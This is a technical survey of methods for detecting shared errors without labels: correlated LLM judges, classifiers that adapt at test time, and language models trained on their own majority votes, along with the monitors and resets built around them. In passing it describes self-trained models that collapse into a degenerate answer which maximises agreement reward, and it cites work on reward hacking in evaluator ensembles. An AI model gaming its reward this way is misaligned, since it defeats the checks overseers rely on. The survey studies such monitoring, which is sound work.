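Mistakes in the reference labels can exaggerate shared errors, because accurate models will all appear wrong wherever the label is wrong. Gun (2026) tested this in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, where twelve language models from nine developers read excerpts from company filings and another model supplied the reference labels. Both models in the typical pair differed from the reference 5.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Gun then examined 11 documents on which all twelve models gave the same answer but the reference gave a different one, and found that the reference was wrong on seven. Correcting those seven labels changed the ratio only from 5.5 to 5.6.

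Correlation limits how much additional language models can help. When several judges give numerical scores with equally large errors, J judges whose errors correlate at ρ are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges, a standard formula that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to language models. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 2.1 independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation can be worth more than 2.5. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli that found a panel of nine leading language models to be worth about two independent votes.

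### The Dawid-Skene ceiling

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether Dawid and Skene's method could at least put an upper limit on false agreement. Two language models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is, so the smaller of their error rates is an upper limit on their false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues estimated the error rates without labels and used the smaller estimate for each pair as the limit. The table shows how many pairs had more false agreement than their estimated limit.

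| Data set | Language models' answers | First type of probe | Second type of probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple factual statements | 9 of 105 | 10 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| Whether one text implies another | 39 of 105 | 40 of 105 | 23 of 105 |
| Questions about a passage | 33 of 91 | 27 of 91 | 0 of 91 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 51 of 78 | 53 of 78 | 51 of 78 |

Overall, the ceiling was too low in 336 of 1,137 cases, or 30%. The estimates could still be inaccurate in the other 70%. For example, if the better language model is wrong on 20% of false claims but the estimate is 10%, false agreement of 9% stays under the ceiling.

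### Why disagreement can't reveal a common error

Gun gives a short proof that the disagreement between two language models contains no information about a mistake they both make. Write each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and let ⊕ be addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so that adding 1 reverses an answer. For a given input, let

- Y be the correct answer,
- c be 1 if a common error reverses every language model's answer, and 0 otherwise,
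- eₘ be 1 if language model m's own error reverses its answer, and 0 otherwise.

Language model m then answers Zₘ = Y ⊕ c ⊕ eₘ. Two language models a and b disagree exactly when Z_a ⊕ Z_b = 1. But

Z_a ⊕ Z_b = (Y ⊕ c ⊕ e_a) ⊕ (Y ⊕ c ⊕ e_b) = e_a ⊕ e_b,

because Y and c each appear twice and cancel. The common error could affect no inputs or half of them, and the disagreement rate would be the same.

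Methods that use the answers themselves have the same limitation, because every answer depends on Y and c only through Y ⊕ c. A method such as Dawid and Skene's can at best recover Y ⊕ c, which corresponds to the single teacher whose mistakes all the classifiers inherit.

Afrin and Shihab prove the equivalent result for numerical scores. Suppose each judge's score for a response is its true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a response is good or all the judges overrate it.

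Their formulas also show why falling disagreement can be misleading. If each of J judges has error variance σ² and their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average score's error is σ²[1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ], and the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ). The two always add up to σ². With five judges and σ² = 1, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces disagreement from 0.64 to 0.16 but increases the average score's error variance from 0.36 to 0.84, even though each judge is as accurate as before.

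### A common error in company filings

Gun found shared errors of this kind in a system that reads American companies' annual reports. Four language models read the same automatically selected passages from 15,600 reports, looking for numerical limits that lenders impose on borrowers, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed one rule that all four models shared, so that they also counted limits found in contracts attached to the reports. The share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points.

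Dawid and Skene's method treated the change of rule as an increase in the share of companies with such limits, from about 22% to 25%. When all four language models found no limit, it estimated the probability that they had missed one at below 0.01%. Gun had two stronger language models read a sample of the reports in full and personally settled the cases where they disagreed. By this standard, about 5% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Under a narrower definition of a limit, the figure was about 1%, still at least 100 times the method's estimate.

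All 16 missed limits in the main sample resulted from rules that the four language models shared, such as which passages they received and which kinds of limit the instructions told them to record. In one case all four found the limit, but a later step discarded it because the sentence ran across a page break. Language models with completely independent weaknesses would have missed the same limits in this system. NELL's promotion rule played a similar role, since every classifier retrained on the beliefs it promoted.

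Label-free estimates can still be accurate when errors partly cancel. In Koomullil's study, Dawid and Skene's method estimated that $14.0 billion of the grants were for research. The estimate based on human labels was $13.5 billion, with an interval from $12.8 billion to $14.2 billion. But a version of the method that allowed for dependent errors gave $15.0 billion, which is outside the interval. Without the human labels, Koomullil would have had no good way to choose between the two label-free estimates.

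### Catching shared errors with contradictory claims

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so a language model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The logical constraints on NELL's categories also used contradictions as evidence of error, but this method applies to errors that two language models share.

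In their example, two language models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. Those 6 can be counted without knowing which claims are true, which shows that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent with each other, so its error can't be detected from them.

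Without further assumptions, no method can certify more. If both language models accept exactly one claim in common, their answers don't show whether that claim is the true one or the false one. The only certain upper limit on false agreement is the share of pairs in which they accept at least one claim in common, which is usually far too high to be useful. If the language models in the example accepted a common claim in 95 of the 100 pairs, their false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

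The share of false agreement that this method certifies depends on how often the language models give contradictory answers. With unadjusted answers, the method certified 71% to 98% of it, depending on the data set, but largely because the models answered yes too often. After adjustment for this bias, the share was 30% to 78%. The guarantee also requires each pair to contain exactly one true claim. Gorbett and colleagues could build such pairs from the structure of their data sets, but a developer would have to generate them for new material, and a badly formed pair could make correct answers look like a shared error.

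Training for consistency weakens the method further. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the second type of probe on only one claim from each pair, contradictions certified 59% to 98% of its false agreement. When they trained it on both claims, which pushes it toward consistent answers, the range fell to 37% to 48%. Self-training that rewards consistency could weaken the method in the same way.

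## Monitoring image classifiers that adapt to unlabeled data

Some image classifiers, like NELL, keep learning after deployment. A classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes in fog or with a dirty lens. In test-time adaptation, developers let the classifier adjust to new images as they arrive, without labels. This is a fast form of self-training, because the classifier learns from its own outputs and may update every few dozen images.

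### Adaptation and collapse

For each image, a classifier gives every class a probability. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is high when they are spread over many classes and zero when one class has all the probability. TENT, a widely used adaptation method, adjusts some of the classifier's parameters after each batch of images to lower the average entropy. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 60% for an image, the adjustment pushes that figure toward 100%. This often improves accuracy, because the class the classifier favors is usually the right one.

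But a classifier that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty also has zero entropy. In a failure called collapse, the classifier assigns most images to a few classes, and its confidence rises while its accuracy falls. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a related method, ETA, on long streams of images whose damage gradually changed. Adaptation raised accuracy from 33.9% to 43.2% on the easiest streams but lowered it from 1.3% to 0.3% on the hardest, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes.

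### Two training runs disagree about as often as each is wrong

One way to monitor such a classifier comes from a result about fixed networks. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network twice and counted how often the two versions disagreed on new, unlabeled images. Two networks that are each wrong 10% of the time could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. The table shows averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

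| Difference between the two runs | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The last two rows are the more useful ones, because a developer can produce the second network without collecting any more labeled data.

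With two classes and equal error rates e, the agreement equation gives a disagreement rate of 2e − 2e₁₂. This equals e only if e₁₂ = e/2, meaning that the networks share exactly half of their mistakes. The method therefore assumes a particular amount of dependence between errors, unlike Platanios and colleagues' exact formula, which assumes independence.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. Let hₖ(x) be the share of runs that assign image x to class k. The group is calibrated if, for every class k and every share q,

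P(Y = k | hₖ(X) = q) = q.

For example, among images that 80% of the runs call cats and 20% call dogs, 80% must show cats. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on these images with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A single run is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If a fraction q of the runs call the images cats, both rates are 2q(1 − q).

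Calibration on average over the classes, a weaker condition, is also sufficient. If the group is imperfectly calibrated, its calibration error limits the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, these limits were 4.4 to 10.1 percentage points, while the actual gaps were 1.2 to 3.3 points.

### When calibration fails

Checking calibration, however, requires true labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason and point out that anyone with the labels could count the mistakes directly. Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when new images resemble the training images.

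Adaptation is meant for images that differ from the training images, and there the assumption of calibration is weaker. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and a data set that adds pictures from another source. On both, calibration became worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the combined data set. Jiang and colleagues had mixed results with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large photo collection, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

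But Kirsch and Gal also found that as disagreement increased, the gap between disagreement and error leveled off, even though calibration kept getting worse. Disagreement may therefore predict error better than the proof guarantees, though a developer can't tell from unlabeled images when it does.

### Training new classifiers to disagree

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes disagreement more informative by training new classifiers to disagree with the deployed one. The method first trains a group of classifiers on the original labeled data and marks every image on which most of the group disagrees with the deployed classifier. It then gives each marked image a pseudo-label that differs from the deployed classifier's answer. The next group trains partly on these pseudo-labels, which helps it find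 more errors, and the cycle repeats. The estimated accuracy is the share of images left unmarked.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 59 tasks. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs, it reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods. The method works only if the new classifiers are either right about the remaining errors or disagree with one another about them. It also requires the original training data and several rounds of training, so it is poorly suited to a classifier that changes with every batch.

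### AETTA

In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) estimate the error rate without training a second network. They make ten temporary copies of the adapted classifier and apply dropout, which randomly switches off some of the units in each copy. If an image is easy for the classifier, the copies should give the same answer as the full version, but some should differ if the image is borderline. The average disagreement between the copies and the full classifier, D, is a first estimate of the error rate.

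This estimate fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose that, for each image in a group, 98% of the copies choose the same one of two classes, but only half of the images belong to that class. Two copies disagree on 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.9% of the images, while each copy is wrong on 50%. If the vote shares were calibrated, 98% of the images would belong to the class. TENT makes this failure more likely because it trains the classifier to be confident, much as training NELL for agreement made agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

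Lee and colleagues therefore increase the estimate when predictions crowd into few classes. They average the predicted probabilities over all the images in a batch and all the copies, then compute the entropy of the result, E. Its largest possible value is log K for K classes, when the averages are equal. Their formula is

estimated error rate = (E / log K)⁻³ × D.

If the predictions are spread evenly over all the classes, the scaling factor is 1. If a ten-class classifier has collapsed to predicting only three classes, in equal proportions, the ratio is log 3 / log 10 = 0.477 and the factor is 0.477⁻³ = 9.2. The table applies the formula to four such cases, all with a disagreement of 8%. The last column assumes that the ten classes are equally common in the images.

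| Classes in use | Scaling factor | Estimated error rate | Lowest possible true error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 23% | 50% |
| 3 | 9.2 | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 36.7 | 293% | 80% |

The correction is rough. With five classes in use it is too small, and with two it gives an impossible error rate, although disagreement would probably also fall as the classifier became more confident. Lee and colleagues derive a more exact equation, but they leave out one of its terms because they can't measure it without labels. They chose the exponent of 3 by experiment. The formula also raises its error estimate when predictions are uneven, so it would overestimate the classifier's error rate on images from a wildlife camera that photographs mostly deer.

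### How accurate were AETTA's estimates?

Lee and colleagues tested the formula with six adaptation methods on three sets of artificially damaged images: CIFAR10-C (10 classes), CIFAR100-C (100 classes) and ImageNet-C (1,000 classes). Each set has 15 types of damage, such as noise, fog and blurring by compression. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the classifiers adapted to one type of damage at a time.

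| Estimate based on | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AETTA | 5.1 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 25.4 | 21.7 |
| Agreement with the original classifier on slightly altered images | 21.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| Accuracy on labeled, undamaged images | 17.7 | 30.0 | 28.7 |
| Plain disagreement | 18.5 | 44.9 | 65.4 |

The last row is a weak test of Jiang and colleagues' result because Lee and colleagues compared each classifier with its own version just before the latest update, not with a separately trained network. Two versions one update apart give nearly the same answers, so the estimated accuracy was always high, and the estimation error was probably close to the classifier's true error rate. In a fairer comparison, they adapted separately trained networks to a continuous stream of damaged CIFAR100-C images. Plain disagreement was off by 8.2 points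 on average, compared with 5.7 for AETTA. The difference was largest for TENT, where the errors were 14.5 and 5.9 points.

Other estimates were sometimes more accurate than AETTA. For EATA, an adaptation method that skips images with unreliable predictions, AETTA was off by 20.2 points on CIFAR100-C, while agreement with the original classifier was off by 8.2. On ImageNet-C, measuring accuracy on labeled, undamaged images gave better estimates for two methods designed for difficult streams, RoTTA (an error of 10.3 points, against 14.8 for AETTA) and SoTTA (16.0 against 17.4). With a larger network, AETTA's errors for these two methods rose to 28.3 and 36.9 points.

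The batch size may have contributed. Each batch contained 64 images, so it could cover at most 64 of ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes. So even a classifier that labels every image correctly with complete confidence has an entropy ratio of at most log 64 / log 1,000 = 0.60. AETTA would multiply that classifier's disagreement by at least 4.6, as if the classifier had partly collapsed.

Accuracy estimates that are off by 5 to 10 points on average are good enough to detect a collapse, in which accuracy may fall by 40 points or more. They would be of little help in detecting a rise in a classifier's error rate from 20% to 25%.

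### Resetting the classifier

A developer who detects a collapse can restore the classifier's original parameters and let it adapt again. Lee and colleagues did this automatically whenever AETTA's last five estimates were lower than the five before them, or when the estimated accuracy fell below a fixed threshold, such as 20%. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 percentage points across the six adaptation methods. Resetting whenever the type of damage changed, which requires knowing when the changes occur, raised it by 8.7 points.

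Nearly all of the gain came from EATA and TENT, which had collapsed. Resets raised accuracy by 48.6 points for EATA, 36.8 for TENT and 1.6 for CoTTA. They lowered it by 5.0 to 6.0 points for the other three methods, which were performing well without resets. A rule that compares neighboring groups of five noisy estimates is likely to cause many unnecessary resets, and each one discards what the classifier has learned. For EATA, resetting after every batch raised accuracy by 51.3 points, more than using AETTA did.

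Lim and colleagues use a simpler signal and a less drastic reset. Much like AETTA, their program uses the entropy of an averaged prediction to measure how concentrated a batch's predictions are. It compares the result with a running average of earlier batches, so a stream that always contains mostly deer doesn't keep causing resets. Disagreement plays a secondary role, since the program updates the running average more slowly when the current classifier disagrees more with the original one. When concentration rises above the running average, the program restores the layers nearest the output, and a larger rise restores more layers. In a test in which ETA collapsed, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88.

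On the hardest streams, a stronger adaptation method called ROID reached an accuracy of 12.5% alone, 15.4% with a full reset every 1,000 batches, and 22.2% with the new scheme. Better timing explains only part of this gain, because the new scheme's resets also did less damage when they lowered accuracy. Using ETA, Lim and colleagues compared accuracy just before and just after each reset. About 40% of the scheduled resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the classifier then took 214 batches to recover. With the new scheme, 38% of resets lowered accuracy, but only by 2.5 points, and recovery took 32 batches.

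False alarms can even improve accuracy, as they did when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold for a reset and the program also reset classifiers that were adapting correctly. They explain that a batch with unusually concentrated predictions would push even these classifiers in the wrong direction, so interrupting the update helps. The experiment used one stream and one adaptation method, and the losses that Lee and colleagues saw with full resets suggest that the finding depends on each reset doing little damage. Late resets were clearly harmful in another experiment, where waiting for a slightly larger rise in concentration lowered ETA's average accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%.

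More recent work also monitors how many classes a model uses. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that this number falls slightly even on balanced streams, and sharply when the mix of classes keeps changing and the classifier adapts quickly. Under those conditions, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs. Adding a stabilizer that counteracts the drop eliminated the collapses and reduced EATA's average error rate from 77% to 57%.

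A sudden change in predictions could still reflect a change in the images. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by storing a bank of examples and periodically reclassifying them. The contents of the bank are known, so if the classifier begins to assign a large share of them to one class, the classifier must have changed, and the program resets it. None of these signals would reveal a classifier that had begun to confuse wolves with dogs, because it could still predict both classes as often as before.

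### Sequential tests for harm

False alarms are acceptable when they only trigger resets that take little effort. Taking a classifier out of service and retraining it takes much more, so a developer needs stronger evidence that it is doing badly. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable because repeating one after every batch will eventually raise an alarm by chance. With a 5% false alarm rate and 100 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

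*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a confidence sequence, a lower limit on the average error rate so far. The limit is recalculated after each batch and has a chosen probability of staying below the true value throughout the stream. The program raises an alarm when the limit exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 percentage points. In the experiments, the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

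Without labels, the program can't count errors directly, so it counts uncertain predictions, those in which the most likely class has a low probability. Some uncertain predictions are correct, and the program estimates how many from labeled images of the original kind. The lower limit, before an allowance for sampling error, is

average error rate ≥ (share of new images with uncertain predictions) − (share of original images with uncertain but correct predictions).

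Suppose 45% of predictions on new images are uncertain, and 10% of predictions on the original images were uncertain but correct. The error rate on the new images is then at least 35%. If the original error rate was 20% and the tolerance is 5 points, the program raises an alarm once it has seen enough images.

The inequality assumes that any increase in the share of uncertain but correct predictions on the new images is no larger than the share of new images on which the classifier is confident and wrong. This held in nearly all of the experiments, but checking it requires labels for the new images. Confident mistakes don't violate the assumption, but they make the lower limit too low, so they lead to missed alarms rather than false ones.

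Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods. With each one, the alarm went off within 25 steps on heavily damaged ImageNet-C images. It did not go off on undamaged images, or on satellite photographs for which the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. For some methods that adapt only a network's last layer, uncertainty was unreliable and the alarm failed when images were severely damaged. Measuring an image's distance from the typical example of its predicted class worked better.

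They also made TENT learn so fast that it collapsed and assigned every image to the same class. The alarm went off soon afterward, which is surprising for a method based on the classifier's own uncertainty. It probably did so because, after each update, the program chooses a new cutoff for "uncertain" by running the adapted classifier on 1,000 labeled images of the original kind. A collapsed classifier gets nearly all of those wrong, so the best cutoff marks almost every prediction as uncertain. The alarm thus relies on labeled data, and measuring accuracy on the same 1,000 images would also have revealed the collapse. These labels would help much less if adaptation damaged the classifier only on the new kind of image.

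The alarm can also be slow, because it is based on the average error rate since the start of the stream. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time for 1,000 batches and 60% of the time after that. The average takes 143 more batches to pass 25%, and more are needed after that to rule out chance. Restarting the average at regular intervals would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a new risk of a false alarm.

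## Monitoring language models trained on their own majority vote

Language models can also train on their own outputs, often by voting. The model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. NELL's classifiers used different views of a phrase, but these votes all come from one model, and the program rewards it for giving the most common answer.

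### How the training works

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their correct answers. For each question, the program samples 64 answers from the model and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. It then gives each of 32 of those answers a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The updated model produces the next round of votes.

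Suppose a model answers A 35% of the time, B 40% of the time, and C 25% of the time, and A is correct. With enough samples, B wins the vote. The table assumes that each round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5.

| Round | A (correct) | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 35.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 69.2% | 12.8% |
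| 5 | 9.6% | 83.5% | 6.9% |

The average reward equals B's share of the votes, so it doubles while the model's accuracy falls from 35% to below 10%. If B were the correct answer, the program would record the same votes and rewards.

With only 64 samples, A would win the first vote by chance about 31% of the time and receive the reward instead of B. After one round of training that rewards B, A's chance of winning the next vote is only about 3%. The first few votes can therefore decide which answer takes over.

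The reward calculation can make this worse. Zuo and colleagues use GRPO, a training algorithm that subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that this favors weak majorities. If a share f of the answers match the pseudo-label, GRPO reinforces each matching answer with strength √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.5 when 80% of the answers match but 2.2 when only 17% do. Their method reinforces the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It would not reinforce B in the first round, but it would still reinforce a wrong answer that already had 80% of the votes.

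Most rewards can be correct even when most pseudo-labels are wrong, which limits the harm the wrong labels do. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American competition. At first, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers varied so much that most wrong answers differed from the wrong pseudo-label and correctly received no reward, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". But whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

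### Gains and collapse

The initial gains are large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Its accuracy on GPQA's graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. On two of the collections, the best results roughly matched those of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model eventually produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.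 This earns the maximum reward because all the samples agree.

Such a collapse is easy to detect without labels. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the difference between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model. A program could also count how many unrelated questions receive the same answer, much as developers check whether an image classifier's predictions are concentrated in a few classes. These signals would show that a collapse had begun, but not when accuracy had peaked. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labeled problems to decide when to stop.

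False majorities on individual questions are harder to notice. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that such majorities become much more common as problems get harder. Their results imply that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a majority vote of 16 answers was wrong on 35% of MATH-500 problems, 51% of AMC problems and 81% of AIME 2024 problems.

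### Why 64 samples aren't 64 witnesses

A language model that is wrong on 20% of questions may give the same wrong answers on every attempt. If it is sampled 64 times, all the samples would then agree on every question, and the majority would still be wrong on 20% of them. If each sample instead had an independent 20% chance of being wrong on each question, the majority would almost never be wrong.

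The samples for one question are independent in the narrower sense that the model generates each without reference to the others. But they all come from the same distribution of answers, so taking more samples only shows more precisely which answer the model gives most often. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote of 5 samples is correct about 32% of the time, but a vote of 65 samples only about 5% of the time.

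Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. The first is that a limited sample may favor an answer other than the model's most frequent one. With two possible answers and a probability ρ of answering correctly, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) for m samples, so it shrinks quickly as m grows. The second is that the model's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. More samples don't reduce this error, and Wang and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. The most frequent answer is the single teacher described earlier, whose mistakes all the samples inherit.

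*Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to rewards drawn from a single view of the data and adds supervision from a second view. This stabilized training, but if the same model judges both views, they can still share mistakes.

### Which problems got better and which got worse

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used correct answers to track individual problems through training and concluded that the gains were "largely an illusion of learning". Across three models and two benchmarks (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They newly learned only 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%. The overall scores did not show this decline because accuracy also rose on problems that the models could already solve some of the time.

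Most of the cases that got worse came from Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three models on MATH-500. If the percentages pool all 1,590 model-problem pairs, about 343 pairs got worse, and 269 of those were Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. On the same benchmark, 13.8% of problems got worse for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

The categories also make learning look rarer than it was. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and ends at 50% or higher. It counts as degraded if it starts at 50% or higher and falls by more than 20 points. A problem that improves from 20% to 100% is classified as "marginal stable". The starting accuracy is an average over the first three checkpoints, so some early learning may count as existing ability.

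Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 1.8% to 33.3% during training. The test has 30 problems, so a starting average of 1.8% means that at most three of them could have had an initial accuracy of 15% or higher. Most of the gain must therefore have come from problems that the model almost never solved before training.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 are hard to reconcile. Its overall accuracy reportedly rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. But accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on 53.8% of the problems, and the model almost always got another 36.4% wrong throughout training. Given the reported changes in each category, its final accuracy could not have been much above 31%. The 52.1% might come from an earlier checkpoint, but the paper does not explain the difference. The evidence that training can lower accuracy on individual problems is still credible, but the size of the effect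 is uncertain.

### The flip rate

Lin and colleagues wanted a label-free warning of this damage. Their main signal is the flip rate, which measures how often the majority answer to a problem changes. If ŷₛ is the majority answer in vote s, the flip rate over the last W votes is

FR = (1/W) × (number of those votes in which ŷₛ ≠ ŷₛ₋₁).

In the three-answer example, two successive votes at the starting probabilities would have different winners nearly half the time. After one round in B's favor, that rate would drop to about 5%.

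The paper also tracks a "match rate", but it uses the term in two senses. In the introduction, it is the share of problems whose majority answer is correct, which requires labels. In the method, it is the share of samples that agree with the majority answer. This second rate can serve as a label-free signal, but it doesn't directly measure correctness.

According to Lin and colleagues, the flip rate rises early in training, while a correct answer can still win some votes, and collapses before accuracy visibly drops. They call this early period the "correct-answer extinction window". For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the window lasted for about the first third of training. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed.

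This order of events is plausible, because a wrong answer has to win the vote consistently before it can displace the correct one. But the paper doesn't report how often a falling flip rate correctly predicted a loss of accuracy. Ordinary majority-vote training ended with accuracy at or above the original model's in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so any overall decline must have been from a peak reached during training.

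### Acting on the warning

Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate in three ways:

- It reduces the weight of a problem's update by up to half while the majority answer keeps changing.
- When the flip rate exceeds 0.3, it gives a small reward to minority answers that have at least 8 of 32 votes, which may include the correct one.
- It skips 70% of updates for problems whose majority answer was once contested but now averages more than half the votes. No more than a quarter of the problems can be skipped in one step.

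The table shows average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks. The two rival methods are SCOPE, which gives more weight to answers the model reached with confidence at each step, and CoVerRL, which trains the model to check answers as well as produce them.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard | SCOPE | CoVerRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
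| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% |

TTRL-Guard's largest gain over ordinary majority-vote training was on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems out of 30. Reducing the update weights alone raised it to 23.3%. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse, counting smaller declines, fell from 60.2% to 28.0% with TTRL-Guard.

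Rival methods outperformed TTRL-Guard in several cases. SCOPE reached 61.7% with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, compared with TTRL-Guard's 57.3%. CoVerRL scored higher with Qwen2.5-7B on AMC problems and with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Lin and colleagues report 52.1% for ordinary majority-vote training with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, well below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues had reported. Part of TTRL-Guard's advantage there may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

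A later test found little benefit from TTRL-Guard. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B on 83 AMC problems. TTRL-Guard reached 70.5%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary majority-vote training. Across these problems and three other benchmarks, TTRL-Guard averaged 46.1% and majority-vote training averaged 45.8%.

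### The same signal for right and wrong answers

The flip rate also falls when a model settles on the correct answer. Lin and colleagues therefore add a variable, HadComp, which switches on permanently once a problem's flip rate exceeds 0.3. It is meant to distinguish harmless agreement on a correct answer from a dangerous takeover by a wrong one.

HadComp records whether the majority answer was ever contested, not whether the right answer won. Suppose answers A and B trade the lead for several votes and B then wins every time. Whether or not B is correct, HadComp switches on, the flip rate falls to zero and B's share of the votes rises. If B is correct, the program marks the problem as high-risk and skips most of the updates that would have reinforced B.

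The variable also misses wrong answers that dominate from the beginning, so TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the weight of problems whose majority answer has been strong and never contested. But this group also includes the easiest problems, which the model nearly always gets right.

A falling flip rate is more worrying for some models than for others. Qwen3-4B got worse on very few MATH-500 problems, so nearly all alarms would be false. For Llama-3.2-3B, many could be genuine. A developer would need labels to tell which case applied.

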